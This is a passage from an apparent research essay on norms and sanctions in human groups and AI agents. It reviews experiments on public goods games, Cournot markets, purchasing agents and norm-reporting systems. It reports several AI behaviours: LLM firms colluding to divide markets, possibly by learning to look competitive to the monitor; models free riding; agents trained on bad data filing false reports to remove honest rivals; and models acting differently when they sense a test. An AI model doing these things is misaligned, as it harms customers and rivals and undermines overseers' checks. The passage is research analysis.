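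Balliet and Van Lange's 2013 meta-analysis of 83 studies in 18 societies found that punishment increased cooperation more where people generally trusted one another. If sanctions mainly did harm by signalling distrust, one might expect them to work worst in trusting societies, which have the most trust to lose. People there may see punishment as a sign that others care about the norm. People in trusting societies also punish cooperators less often, which would make punishment more effective whatever people thought it meant.

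### What the three views can absorb

The view that incentives are enough can explain much of what sanctions do. It predicts that a 90 per cent chance of inspection will work and a 10 per cent chance won't, and it can explain parents' behaviour in both Haifa and Asnières by what they expected to happen to them. It has no good explanation for why more than half of participants waited at a light that nobody enforced. Its defenders can say that 50 cents is too little to make people think carefully, but most participants who had just answered questions about the cost of waiting still waited. The experiments can't rule out that obedience would collapse at $500.

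If norm-following is a motive of its own, we would expect people to obey rules that nothing enforces, as they do, although social expectations seem to matter at least as much as unconditional respect for the rule. Sanctions are harder to explain, because this view alone doesn't predict whether a fine will strengthen the motive, weaken it or leave it unchanged. To predict that, one has to know what people think the fine means.

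If people come to value what they repeatedly do, a sanction can create a lasting motive to obey only if it first gets them to obey. The fine for late parents in Haifa never did, so they spent its twelve weeks getting used to being late. Their lateness after the fine ended is therefore consistent with the view that incentives leave lasting motives, even though that view seems to predict that people who grow used to a sanction will go on obeying without it.

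Better evidence for this view comes from an experiment Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand published in 2016. Some participants first played repeated games in which cooperation was in their interest because they were likely to meet the same partners again, and others played games in which it wasn't. Everyone then played anonymous one-off games. People from the cooperative environment were more generous and more willing to punish selfishness, even though neither benefited them any longer.

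Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz found a similar pattern across countries, also in 2016. They asked 2,568 young people in 23 countries to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. People lied more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. As with antisocial punishment, the causation could run either way.

Peysakhovich and Rand measured habits that were less than an hour old, and Gächter and Schulz could not vary the institutions that people grew up with. A more direct test would be to abolish a sanction that has worked for years, such as the one in Asnières, and see whether parents still come on time.

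## Do artificial agents follow norms, respond to sanctions, or neither?

Researchers can easily test how artificial agents behave without punishment by copying a group of them, turning off punishment in one copy and comparing the two. A town is unlikely to try this with people by abolishing an effective fine for lateness just to see whether parents still come on time. Interpreting the result is harder, because artificial agents acquire their habits differently from people.

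Developers usually train artificial agents with rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after some of them, and adjusts its internal settings so that it repeats the rewarded actions more often. Large language models first learn to predict human-written text, and developers then typically reward the answers that people prefer. After training, the settings normally stay fixed and the rewards stop. An agent that was rewarded for contributing in practice games may therefore keep contributing in later games without any reward.

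The usual test of intrinsic norm-following is whether someone still complies without rewards or punishments. An artificial agent can pass this test too easily, because habits rewarded in training can persist after the rewards stop. An agent that had been rewarded for keeping its tokens would also go on keeping them for nothing. Asking what the habit depends on is more informative. Training might produce an agent that contributes whenever its group expects contributions, or one that works out which choice earns the most tokens and makes it. The second agent would contribute under threat of punishment and stop when the threat ended, even though the tokens are only numbers in a text and it never gets to spend them. Its response to sanctions can therefore itself be a habit left over from training.

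### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose looking for norms in a group's behaviour before asking what moves its members. They worry that researchers who look only for human motives will miss norms that machines keep up in some other way. They offer three tests, which work for people, animals or programs:

- *Regularity.* Do the agents' choices become more alike?
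- *Removal.* If the agents lose the means to reward or punish one another, does the regularity disappear?
- *Rerun.* If the group starts again many times under similar conditions, does it settle on different behaviour in different runs?

Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water hole aren't following a norm, because they would drink there even if they ignored one another. High-frequency traders do affect one another, since each firm buys faster connections because its rivals have. But their race always leads to the highest speed current technology allows, so it fails the rerun test. Sharecropping in India is a better example of a norm. In a survey of more than 300 villages, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, while otherwise similar villages used different terms.

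If agents in the four-player game contribute everything while they can punish and nothing once they can't, punishment maintains the contributions. If the agents settle on full contributions in some runs and none in others, contributing is a norm in the runs where they contribute.

Agents might also keep contributing after punishment ends. Anagnou and Salge still count this as a norm if the same group used to enforce it, as with people who have internalised a rule. They call it an emulated regularity if the group never enforced it, meaning that the agents reproduce a pattern that another community maintained. A language model that shares generously with strangers from the first round may be doing this, since it learned from text by people who praise sharing and criticise meanness.

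The removal test shows what sustains cooperation in a group, but not why each member cooperates. When punishment ends, a selfish agent might stop contributing because it no longer faces a penalty, and three conditional followers might then stop because the selfish agent did.

The rerun test oddly implies that a group has no norm if it punishes free riders and reaches full contributions in every run. The result can also depend on the size of the group. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025), language-model agents met in pairs and each picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Populations of 24 agents came to agree on a name, but the name differed between runs. Flint and colleagues (2026) found that above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents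 to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the same kind of convention can be a norm in a small population but not in a large one.

### Where a language model's stakes come from

Punishment works only if it affects something the agent acts as if it cares about, which Anagnou and Salge call a stake. An experimenter can write a stake into the prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do, for example by telling it to collect as many points as possible. This stake lasts only while the prompt is part of the model's input. Other stakes come from training and are present in every conversation. For example, a model may act as if pleasing the user mattered because developers rewarded answers that users liked.

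In most experiments, the prompt states the stakes. The naming game prompt listed the points and instructed each agent to maximise its total. The agents' agreement therefore shows that language models can maintain a convention when they are told that agreement earns points, which formal models of conventions already predict. It is much weaker evidence of how a purchasing agent would behave if its firm told it to "get a good deal" but put no score on the deal or on fair treatment of the supplier.

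A researcher can look for stakes that models learned in training by describing a situation without saying what is valuable in it. Bito and colleagues (2026) had six models vote in a simulated meeting, on questions with no correct answer, after the other participants had argued for the opposite side. Five of the six gave in more often when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would go on working with the same colleagues. The prompt never said that a bad review mattered, so the models had presumably learned from human writing to treat it as a sanction.

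One objection is that training by reward is itself a form of social enforcement, since people approve of some answers and not others. Anagnou and Salge agree, but point out that the developers supply the stake as well as the reward, and that the agents who later show the behaviour never enforced it on one another. This is the main difference from internalisation in people. A child who picks up a custom that nobody enforces any more still lives among people who could start enforcing it again.

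Anagnou and Salge also warn that a language-model agent may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to change, then behave as before. Experimenters therefore have to measure what agents do rather than what they say.

### Paying learning agents to punish

Before researchers commonly used language models as subjects, they studied norms among reinforcement-learning agents in simple simulated worlds. These agents face the second-order problem directly, because an agent that learns from reward will not learn to punish others if doing so lowers its own reward overall. Each team therefore had to decide how punishing would benefit the punisher.

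Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave learning agents an internal reward. In one of the study's two worlds, agents eat berries and can replant them in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it fills, so everyone gains if all plant the same colour, but each agent would rather eat than plant. Half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green and none prefers blue. Agents can also zap one another with a beam, which freezes the target for a while. The target loses 10 points if it is hit again soon afterwards.

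Every agent sees a public record of who zapped whom and learns to predict what the group will punish. It earns a bonus for zapping when it predicts disapproval and loses twice as much for zapping when it predicts none. Groups of these agents came closer to planting a single colour than ordinary learning agents did, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost from being zapped. Different runs settled on different colours, as the rerun test requires. Some settled on blue, so these agents could enforce a norm that left everyone worse off than another colour would have, much as the four players could enforce a useless ceremony.

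In the other world, where agents clean up pollution, the group's earnings rose and then fell if agents kept updating their predictions throughout training. Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't establish why, but they avoided the problem by stopping the predictor from learning after a certain point. One explanation they suggest is that agents forget how to judge an offence that no longer happens, much as enforcement decayed in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations once defections became rare.

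Frequent violations may also help agents learn to enforce rules. Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) gave agents "silly rules" against harmless acts. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) report in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that agents with such rules punished the wrong targets less often, because the extra rules made it easier to learn which punishments were right. Punishers gained from a correct punishment, much as if they could take the offender's property. Food was plentiful and no agent's interests conflicted with the group's, so the experiment is about learning to enforce a rule rather than cooperation.

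Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents played a two-player game in which each did better by defecting, and could then punish their partner. An agent that punished lost 10 points and took 3 from its partner. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. In the other, it got 12 back, for a net gain of 2. In the first version, reputation had to make up for the loss. Punishing a defector raised an agent's public score by 2, punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3, and agents could use the scores to choose partners.

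Punishment between partners increased cooperation, and it worked better when agents could choose partners by reputation. Cooperation was highest when outsiders could punish as well, but groups in which only partners punished each other earned the most.

In all three projects, the designers rewarded agents for punishing correctly, either directly or through reputation. In two of them, Köster's and Dasgupta and Musolesi's, the designers also decided which punishments were correct. The results show that agents can learn to enforce norms when they are rewarded for it, but not who would reward them outside a simulation.

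### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

Language-model agents can play such games without further training, so experimenters can test whether they punish when nobody has rewarded them for it in that game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same model played fifteen rounds. Before each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members couldn't. It then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group. The multiplier and the price of punishment were the same as in the four-player game, and a reward moved 1 token from giver to receiver.

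If all seven agents join the same group, contributing everything costs an agent 15.4 tokens, compared with 12 in a group of four. But if the other six each spent one token on punishing a free rider, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, which is enough to make free riding unprofitable.

In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Reasoning models are models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

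| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
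| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. The evidence that reasoning models become free riders is weaker. It comes mostly from o1-mini, since o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini each played only once, and the medium-effort o3-mini never free rode. The reasoning models also differ from the others in ways besides reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused their lower contributions.

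People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed an average of 18.3 tokens and came to prefer the group with sanctions, as most of the other models did. But people punished about five times for every three times they rewarded, while every language model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o nearly always joined the group with sanctions and then hardly punished anyone, so its contributions can't have depended on much actual punishment, though they may have depended on the threat of it.

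When o1-mini explained why it contributed nothing, it wrote that its group had no way to enforce cooperation and that keeping its tokens would earn it the most. Hume's sensible knave reasons the same way, though o1-mini had itself chosen the group without enforcement.

### When punishment lowered contributions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had language models play the four-player game. Groups played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. All the agents came from one family, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

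| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | No clear pattern |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | No clear pattern |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

Punishment lowered final-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In the experiments with people that Teo uses for comparison, it raised contributions by about 12 tokens. The agents contributed slightly more without punishment, so by the removal test it was not maintaining their contributions. They had apparently acquired the habit of contributing in training.

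Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, as people in Athens and Muscat sometimes did. People often do this in revenge, but the models didn't. Being punished in one round was almost unrelated to punishing in the next, and two of the three sizes already punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. These patterns varied considerably with the wording of the prompt, so they may not be reliable.

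The agents may also have decided what to contribute without knowing that others could fine them, because none of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions punishment. People in laboratory experiments know about the fines from the start. Teo's software also recorded no punishment when it couldn't read a model's decision about punishing, so the agents may have tried to punish more than the data show.

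Other results from the same study suggest that these models respond to incentives only in a general way. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round than when it would end after ten rounds. The folk theorem predicts a difference in this direction. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model gave its usual amount in all but one version of the test. An agent that followed incentives would respond most strongly to that announcement. Teo concludes that the model recognises the kind of game and plays a fixed response to it.

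The same model looked like a conditional follower when Teo asked how much it would give if the others gave a stated amount. Its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others gave, close to the range for people who cooperate conditionally. In actual play, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round without punishment, while the models' average contribution rose slightly at every model size.

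### A manager who can punish

Punishment worked better when one agent was in charge of it. In Seyedin, Yun and colleagues' *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of five agents played a public goods game for twenty rounds, sometimes with a manager who could punish or reward the others. Each token the manager spent on punishment took 3 from the target. An agent gained 13.6 tokens by withholding all 20 of its own, so the manager could make withholding unprofitable by spending 5.

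Grok 3 contributed in 16 per cent of its decisions without a manager and in all of them with one. Seyedin and colleagues credit the difference to punishment, but only the agents in the managed groups could talk to one another. When the experimenters allowed conversation without a manager, Grok 3's contribution rate rose from 4.5 to 95 per cent, so talking may explain most of the increase in the managed groups.

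A comparison of mixed groups is more convincing, because the agents could talk in both conditions and only the presence of an elected manager differed. Each group contained five of the six models. With a manager, the groups cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five groups that included Qwen Plus, and by half a point in the group that didn't. In the unmanaged groups with both Qwen Plus and Grok 3, those two gradually moved towards contributing nothing. The manager thus seems to have kept a few agents cooperating, while most continued to cooperate without one.

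These percentages don't measure how much each agent gave, because giving 1 token counted as cooperating just as much as giving 20. They also vary widely between experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing with copies of itself without conversation or a manager, cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one and 55.5 per cent in another. With only about five trials per condition, a 10-point difference in a single group could easily be chance, but the pattern across all five groups with Qwen Plus is less likely to be.

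### Metanorms among language models

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) rebuilt Axelrod's metanorms game with language models and found that agents could evolve to punish those who failed to punish defectors. But when prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two runs out of ten, and they punished anyone who punished cheating. According to Anagnou and Salge, the researchers think the agents saw such punishment as a disturbance of the order. The experimenters also designed the simulation so that successful strategies gained a larger share of the next generation. Neither this study nor the restaurant simulation by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, in which prompts prescribed each agent's strategy, shows that language models would punish non-punishers unprompted.

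Language models seem to overestimate how much people punish. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, how onlookers would react to 450 everyday violations. People thought a stranger would do nothing about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a close friend or relative. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation and too little inaction. When asked what onlookers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

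The models in the public goods experiment did the opposite and rarely punished. A model's predictions about how other people punish are apparently a poor guide to how it will punish. These predictions could still matter, because in Hadfield and Weingast's theory agents obey the rules they expect others to enforce. An agent that expects too much punishment might obey rules that nobody would enforce.

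### Known games, stated goals and older models

Language models are trained on text about public goods games. The prompts in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues named the game, and a model that recognises it could reproduce either the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing, or the typical human result, which is to start by contributing about half. Either response would look like a disposition to follow norms or respond to incentives, even though the model was only repeating material from its training data.

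Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to avoid this problem by hiding the payoffs. Their agents fished from a shared lake and had to infer from their catches how their choices affected their earnings. The agents could pay to punish one another, see how well others had done, and vote each round on a rule for the group.

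Groups lasted an average of 16 rounds when agents could neither vote nor see how others were doing, 18 when they could only see how others were doing, and 27 when they could only vote. An agreed rule therefore seems to help even when agents don't have a payoff table. But the experimenters gave each agent a starting principle, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or a selfish alternative, so the prompt still included some guidance on what to value. They also removed punishment only in tests with simple rule-following programs, whose cooperation then collapsed, so it remains unknown whether punishment had any effect on the language models.

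When fish were plentiful, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept its groups going longer than any other model did, which counts against the idea that reasoning generally undermines cooperation. However, some groups in that setting starved because they fished too little, so to last a long time, groups had to catch enough fish as well as show restraint.

Giving agents a goal makes it harder to tell whether they follow norms. Seyedin and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own earnings. An agent that free rides after that instruction is obeying the experimenter, which is arguably a kind of norm-following, and its behaviour doesn't show how it would treat a group's norms without the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o still contributed about half their tokens when there was no manager and no conversation. Because the game lasted twenty rounds, they could have been sharing out of habit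 or to increase their earnings in later rounds.

Results from one model may also be weak evidence about the next. Affonso (2026), whose work Teo describes, ran twenty-five models through thirty-eight games and found that the most cooperative model cooperated forty-eight times as often as the least. Unlike Qwen 2.5, those models defected in the last round of games with a known end, as incentives predict. Teo suggests that only more capable models may be able to work backwards from the last round. By late 2026 developers had released much stronger models than the ones in these public goods games, so the games are poor evidence about current systems. If the newer models are better at working out which actions benefit them most, they may respond more to real sanctions and exploit the lack of them more often, but their training could also have the opposite effect.

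### Working out which rule a group enforces

An agent can't follow a norm or avoid its sanctions if it can't tell what the norm is. Hadfield and others use the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out from a group's reactions which norms it enforces, and to act on them. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, measured this ability with rules that no model could have learned in training.

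In one experiment, a newcomer running the small model Gemma-3 4B joins two established agents to answer difficult exam questions. The established agents follow a hidden rule, such as using the made-up word "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the established agents share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise they reply only "No response." Their help makes the newcomer's answers more accurate, so it has an incentive to learn the rule. The experiment used 48 such rules.

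Agents that had only a record of earlier conversations mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the model was the much stronger Claude Sonnet. They did better with an extra component that rewrote the newcomer's message to fit the group, sometimes after stating the rule it had inferred. Success still varied greatly with the type of rule and the model used for the component.

The experimenters then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the better a model followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied. In one case the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the component inferred that every message must also contain the word "side", the made-up word "velmish" and a second symbol.

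Copying every habit can be sensible if the habits have no downside, because the newcomer gets the help it wants and could find out which habits are unnecessary only by risking a refusal. The measure may also overstate how much the newcomer copies, because it counts any interaction in which the newcomer copies at least one habit. If a newcomer copied each of three habits 30 per cent of the time, independently, it would copy at least one of them about 66 per cent of the time.

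Wynn and colleagues therefore tested habits that were a disadvantage to copy. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it about the limit, and gave the established agents habits that would use up about half of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that understood the rule should have dropped the sonnet and kept the symbol. Instead, both accuracy and rule-following fell for nearly all the models. Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following rules, lost more than half of its performance on both. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

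The word limit is an indirect penalty, and it may have caused some of the decline itself by making some rules impossible to follow. One of the experimenters' example rules is to write more than 400 words, which is impossible under a 200-word limit. But this wouldn't explain why the models that had copied the most habits had the largest losses.

These newcomers fit neither the incentive view nor the view that agents follow norms for their own sake. They had a reason to obey and often did, but they didn't distinguish behaviour the group enforced from behaviour it merely displayed. An experimenter could test whether an agent can make this distinction by letting it leave out one habit at a time and seeing whether it stops repeating the ones whose absence brings no refusal.

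## Building agents and institutions that cooperate

A company that lets a software agent buy its supplies wants the agent to follow the rules even when breaking one would save money. It can look for an agent that is disposed to obey, or it can use checks and penalties to make disobedience unprofitable. Legislators face the same choice with people, but they have to take people's motives largely as they find them, whereas a developer can train an agent's habits and test them before anyone relies on the agent. How far a designer should depend on those habits depends partly on whether training produces them and partly on what they add to existing sanctions.

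### Preventing violations or punishing them

Designers of multi-agent systems, in which many programs act in a shared environment, have long had two ways to uphold a norm. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes both. The system can prevent the forbidden act, which researchers call regimentation, or it can monitor agents and penalise those who commit the act, which they call enforcement. In the four-player game, software that accepted only contributions of 20 tokens would prevent defection, while the 18-token penalty punishes it.

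Prevention seems to avoid the second-order problem, since nobody has to take on the work of punishing an act that can't happen. It works well when a program can recognise the act before it takes effect, as when a file system blocks an edit from someone who doesn't own the file. A norm against misleading advertisements is harder to enforce this way, because something has to judge each advertisement in advance and will block some honest ones. The judging also takes effort. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a website where agents read one another's posts before publication and discard those that break the rules. Every reader would rather skip the reading, so this prevents violations only if the readers have a reason to do it.

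### A written rule and an enforced one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written prohibition with monitored sanctions in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and a product's price falls as its total output rises. Two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products, and each round they chose how much of each to make. Each agent was prompted to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices and market shares.

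In the earlier study on which this market is based, each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs can be the reverse. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls as the firms make more of it. If each firm does the best it can given what the other produces, both firms make both products and the price settles at about $63. If each firm instead makes only the product it can make for $40, both become monopolists, charge $70 and earn about 25 per cent more at their customers' expense. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore measured collusion by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under ordinary competition.

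Some pairs of agents played without any rules. For others, every prompt included a notice prohibiting collusion and market division. For the rest, a program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each version had 90 runs across six pairings of three models.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
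|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written prohibition gave no reliable improvement. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's average score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings.

The fines were large enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, this requires the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If competition earns a firm 100, dividing the market earns it about 125. A fine of 35 per cent then takes about 44, so it cancels the gain of 25 if it is imposed in at least 56 per cent of rounds. At the 100 per cent rate, a fine in one round in five is enough. But the threat alone didn't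 deter the firms. The program warned, fined or suspended at least one of them in 81 of the 90 runs, and imposed 427 fines in all.

Some of the improvement may have come from information, since firms under review also read that they should diversify across products and how many more clean rounds they needed to regain good standing. The program monitored much the same measures that the experimenters used to score collusion, so a firm could have scored well by learning to look competitive on those measures while keeping prices up in another way. Total profits did fall by 16 per cent compared with the unregulated market, though the fines may account for part of that.

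The experiment doesn't test whether agents can follow a norm for its own sake, because the prohibition was only a passage in the prompt, next to an instruction to maximise profit, and not a disposition acquired in training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues make this distinction and warn against confusing the prohibition with Constitutional AI, which uses written principles during training.

### What a model brings to the rule

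Other agents have almost always obeyed a written rule that carried no stated penalty. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and told them to watch costs. The prompt included a note from the legal department that state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. For an order of toner, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and offered better quality and faster delivery. When the note mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time.

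The models differed much more once the wording changed. For four of them, the table shows the percentage of orders that went to a certified supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Optional rule, large fine | Regulation mentioned, no command or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 68 | 60 |
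| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 | 40 |

The small fine was $2,400, equal to what the company would save by breaking the rule, and the prompt described an audit as unlikely. An agent that weighs costs should therefore break the rule, and Gemini 3 Flash usually did. Seven of the twelve models obeyed less often when the prompt mentioned this fine, and the other five still obeyed every time. (The paper's text reports a drop for all twelve, but its results contradict this.) This looks like crowding out, though the models may also have inferred from the low chance of an audit that nobody took the regulation seriously. In either case, adding a weak sanction to a rule that agents already obey can make them obey it less often.

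Since every model received the same words, the differences must come from the models, presumably in large part from their training. But Okamoto and colleagues couldn't predict them from benchmark scores or from developers' accounts of how they trained each model. A company that wants an obedient purchasing agent would therefore have to test candidate models on tasks close to the real job.

It isn't clear why a written rule worked so much better here than in the Cournot market. The purchasing rule was easy to apply and called for one choice by one agent. The market rule was vaguer, and the firms saw their earnings every round. Either difference could explain the result.

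Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, come closer to testing training itself, because they varied the training and kept the written norms the same. They trained some copies of a model on bad advice and insecure code, and others on good advice and secure code. They then told all the copies to follow the norms in simulated settings unrelated to the training material. The copies trained on bad material broke the norms substantially more often. Training can therefore weaken norm-following well beyond the situations it covers, but this doesn't show that developers can strengthen norm-following as easily.

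An agent may also obey the law only because its user asked it to. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested agents on commercial tasks in which they could use copyrighted material, and reports far fewer violations when agents were instructed to comply with copyright. When they were instructed to disregard the law, models with publicly downloadable weights chose copyrighted material much more often, while proprietary models changed less. Obedience that depends on the user's instructions protects the user's interests rather than the copyright holder's.

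### Training values or training rules

Developers disagree about what kind of disposition to aim for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, mostly favours cultivating good values and judgement over setting clear rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic argues that rules may fail to anticipate some situations, and that people trust experienced professionals to use judgement instead of a checklist. According to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. Anthropic also thinks that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to take hold in training, but concedes that the model's outputs may not always match the document.

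OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more weight on rules that people can read and check. OpenAI says the document combines background values with explicit rules and serves as a public reference for outsiders to understand and criticise the company's approach.

Judgement is more useful than rules in unforeseen situations, but it makes violations harder to recognise. If an agent may depart from a rule for good reasons, onlookers have to decide whether its reason was good, as the roommates struggled to do with excuses about the cleaning. Explicit rules give everyone a shared classification of what to punish, so they suit a designer who also wants to use sanctions. Neither company's reasons are evidence that its training works.

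### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for tell them to break the law or would gain if they did. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principal and break the law whenever doing so serves the principal and the risk is worth taking. A henchman treats law as Hume's sensible knave treats honesty, but on someone else's behalf. The paper calls for agents that behave as if they took Hart's internal point of view, and leaves open whether a machine can actually take it.

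Their main argument is that after-the-fact sanctions deter an AI agent less than a person. An official who breaks the law may go to prison or be sued, but an AI agent does not fear these penalties. It has only its principal's liability to consider, and legal immunity may reduce that to very little when the principal is a government.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, causing the prisoner to lose their sight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. The staff who withheld the medicine would have been deceived, and the state might be immune, in which case nobody would owe the prisoner damages.

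They also argue that societies already build obedience to the law into powerful artificial bodies instead of relying on penalties alone. Courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and directors who make it do so breach their duties. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Replacing them with henchmen would remove that safeguard.

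O'Keefe and colleagues keep sanctions in their proposal and accept that fines and lawsuits can discourage people from using henchmen in many settings. They want proof of lawfulness before deployment mainly where the stakes are high, as in government. They don't require agents to obey every minor law or avoid all legal risk.

It is hard to prove that an agent will keep complying with the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can embed legal compliance durably. The purchasing experiment partly supports this doubt, because most models that obeyed a plain command perfectly did worse when the wording or the penalty changed. A regulator who had tested only the plain command would have passed ten of the twelve models. Some models also behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, so an agent may pass because it recognises the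 test.

### False accusations

Agents with bad dispositions can also misuse the institution meant to restrain them. Ye and Steinhardt put equal numbers of good and bad agents into three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, competing as chatbot services, and fishing a shared lake. Agents could report one another for breaking the norms, and under the simplest system any report permanently removed the accused agent.

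In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad material filed many false reports against rivals, although nothing in their training or prompts had suggested it. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. A marketing agent gains by removing any competitor, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most by removing those who take too many fish. The bad agents therefore seem to have reported whomever it was useful to remove.

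Checking each report with a small language model before acting on it helped in every test, but a liar whose report failed could file another. Removing any agent whose report failed deterred liars and sometimes worked best. In one test, however, it did worse than removing agents at random, because both honest agents and the checker sometimes make mistakes.

The most dependable system gave each agent a reliability score and made successive false reports count more heavily. The score is

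(2 + v) / (3 + v + p)

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker upheld and p is its total penalty for false ones. Every agent starts at 2/3. If the penalty factor is 3, the first false report adds 3 to p, the next adds 6, and the one after that adds 9. A report adds its author's score to a suspicion total for the accused, and the checker looks at the accused only when that total reaches 2/3.

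If each false report added only 1 to p, an agent that filed ten true reports and ten false ones would score 12/23, or about 0.52, and could keep mixing lies with truth indefinitely. With the escalating penalty, p is 165 and the score is 12/178, or about 0.07, so it would take ten reports from such agents to trigger a single check. The penalty is also hard on honest agents, who need six upheld reports to get back to 2/3 after one mistake.

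When both removed bad agents at the same rate, the best system removed half as many good agents as the simplest one. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. A low score never removes an agent and only reduces the influence of its later reports, so an honest mistake does limited damage.

This is a metanorm against punishing the wrong target, much like the one people enforced in Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman's experiment. It depends on a checker that nobody has corrupted. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could attack the checker directly, a case their experiments don't cover.

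### Goodwill that breaks rules

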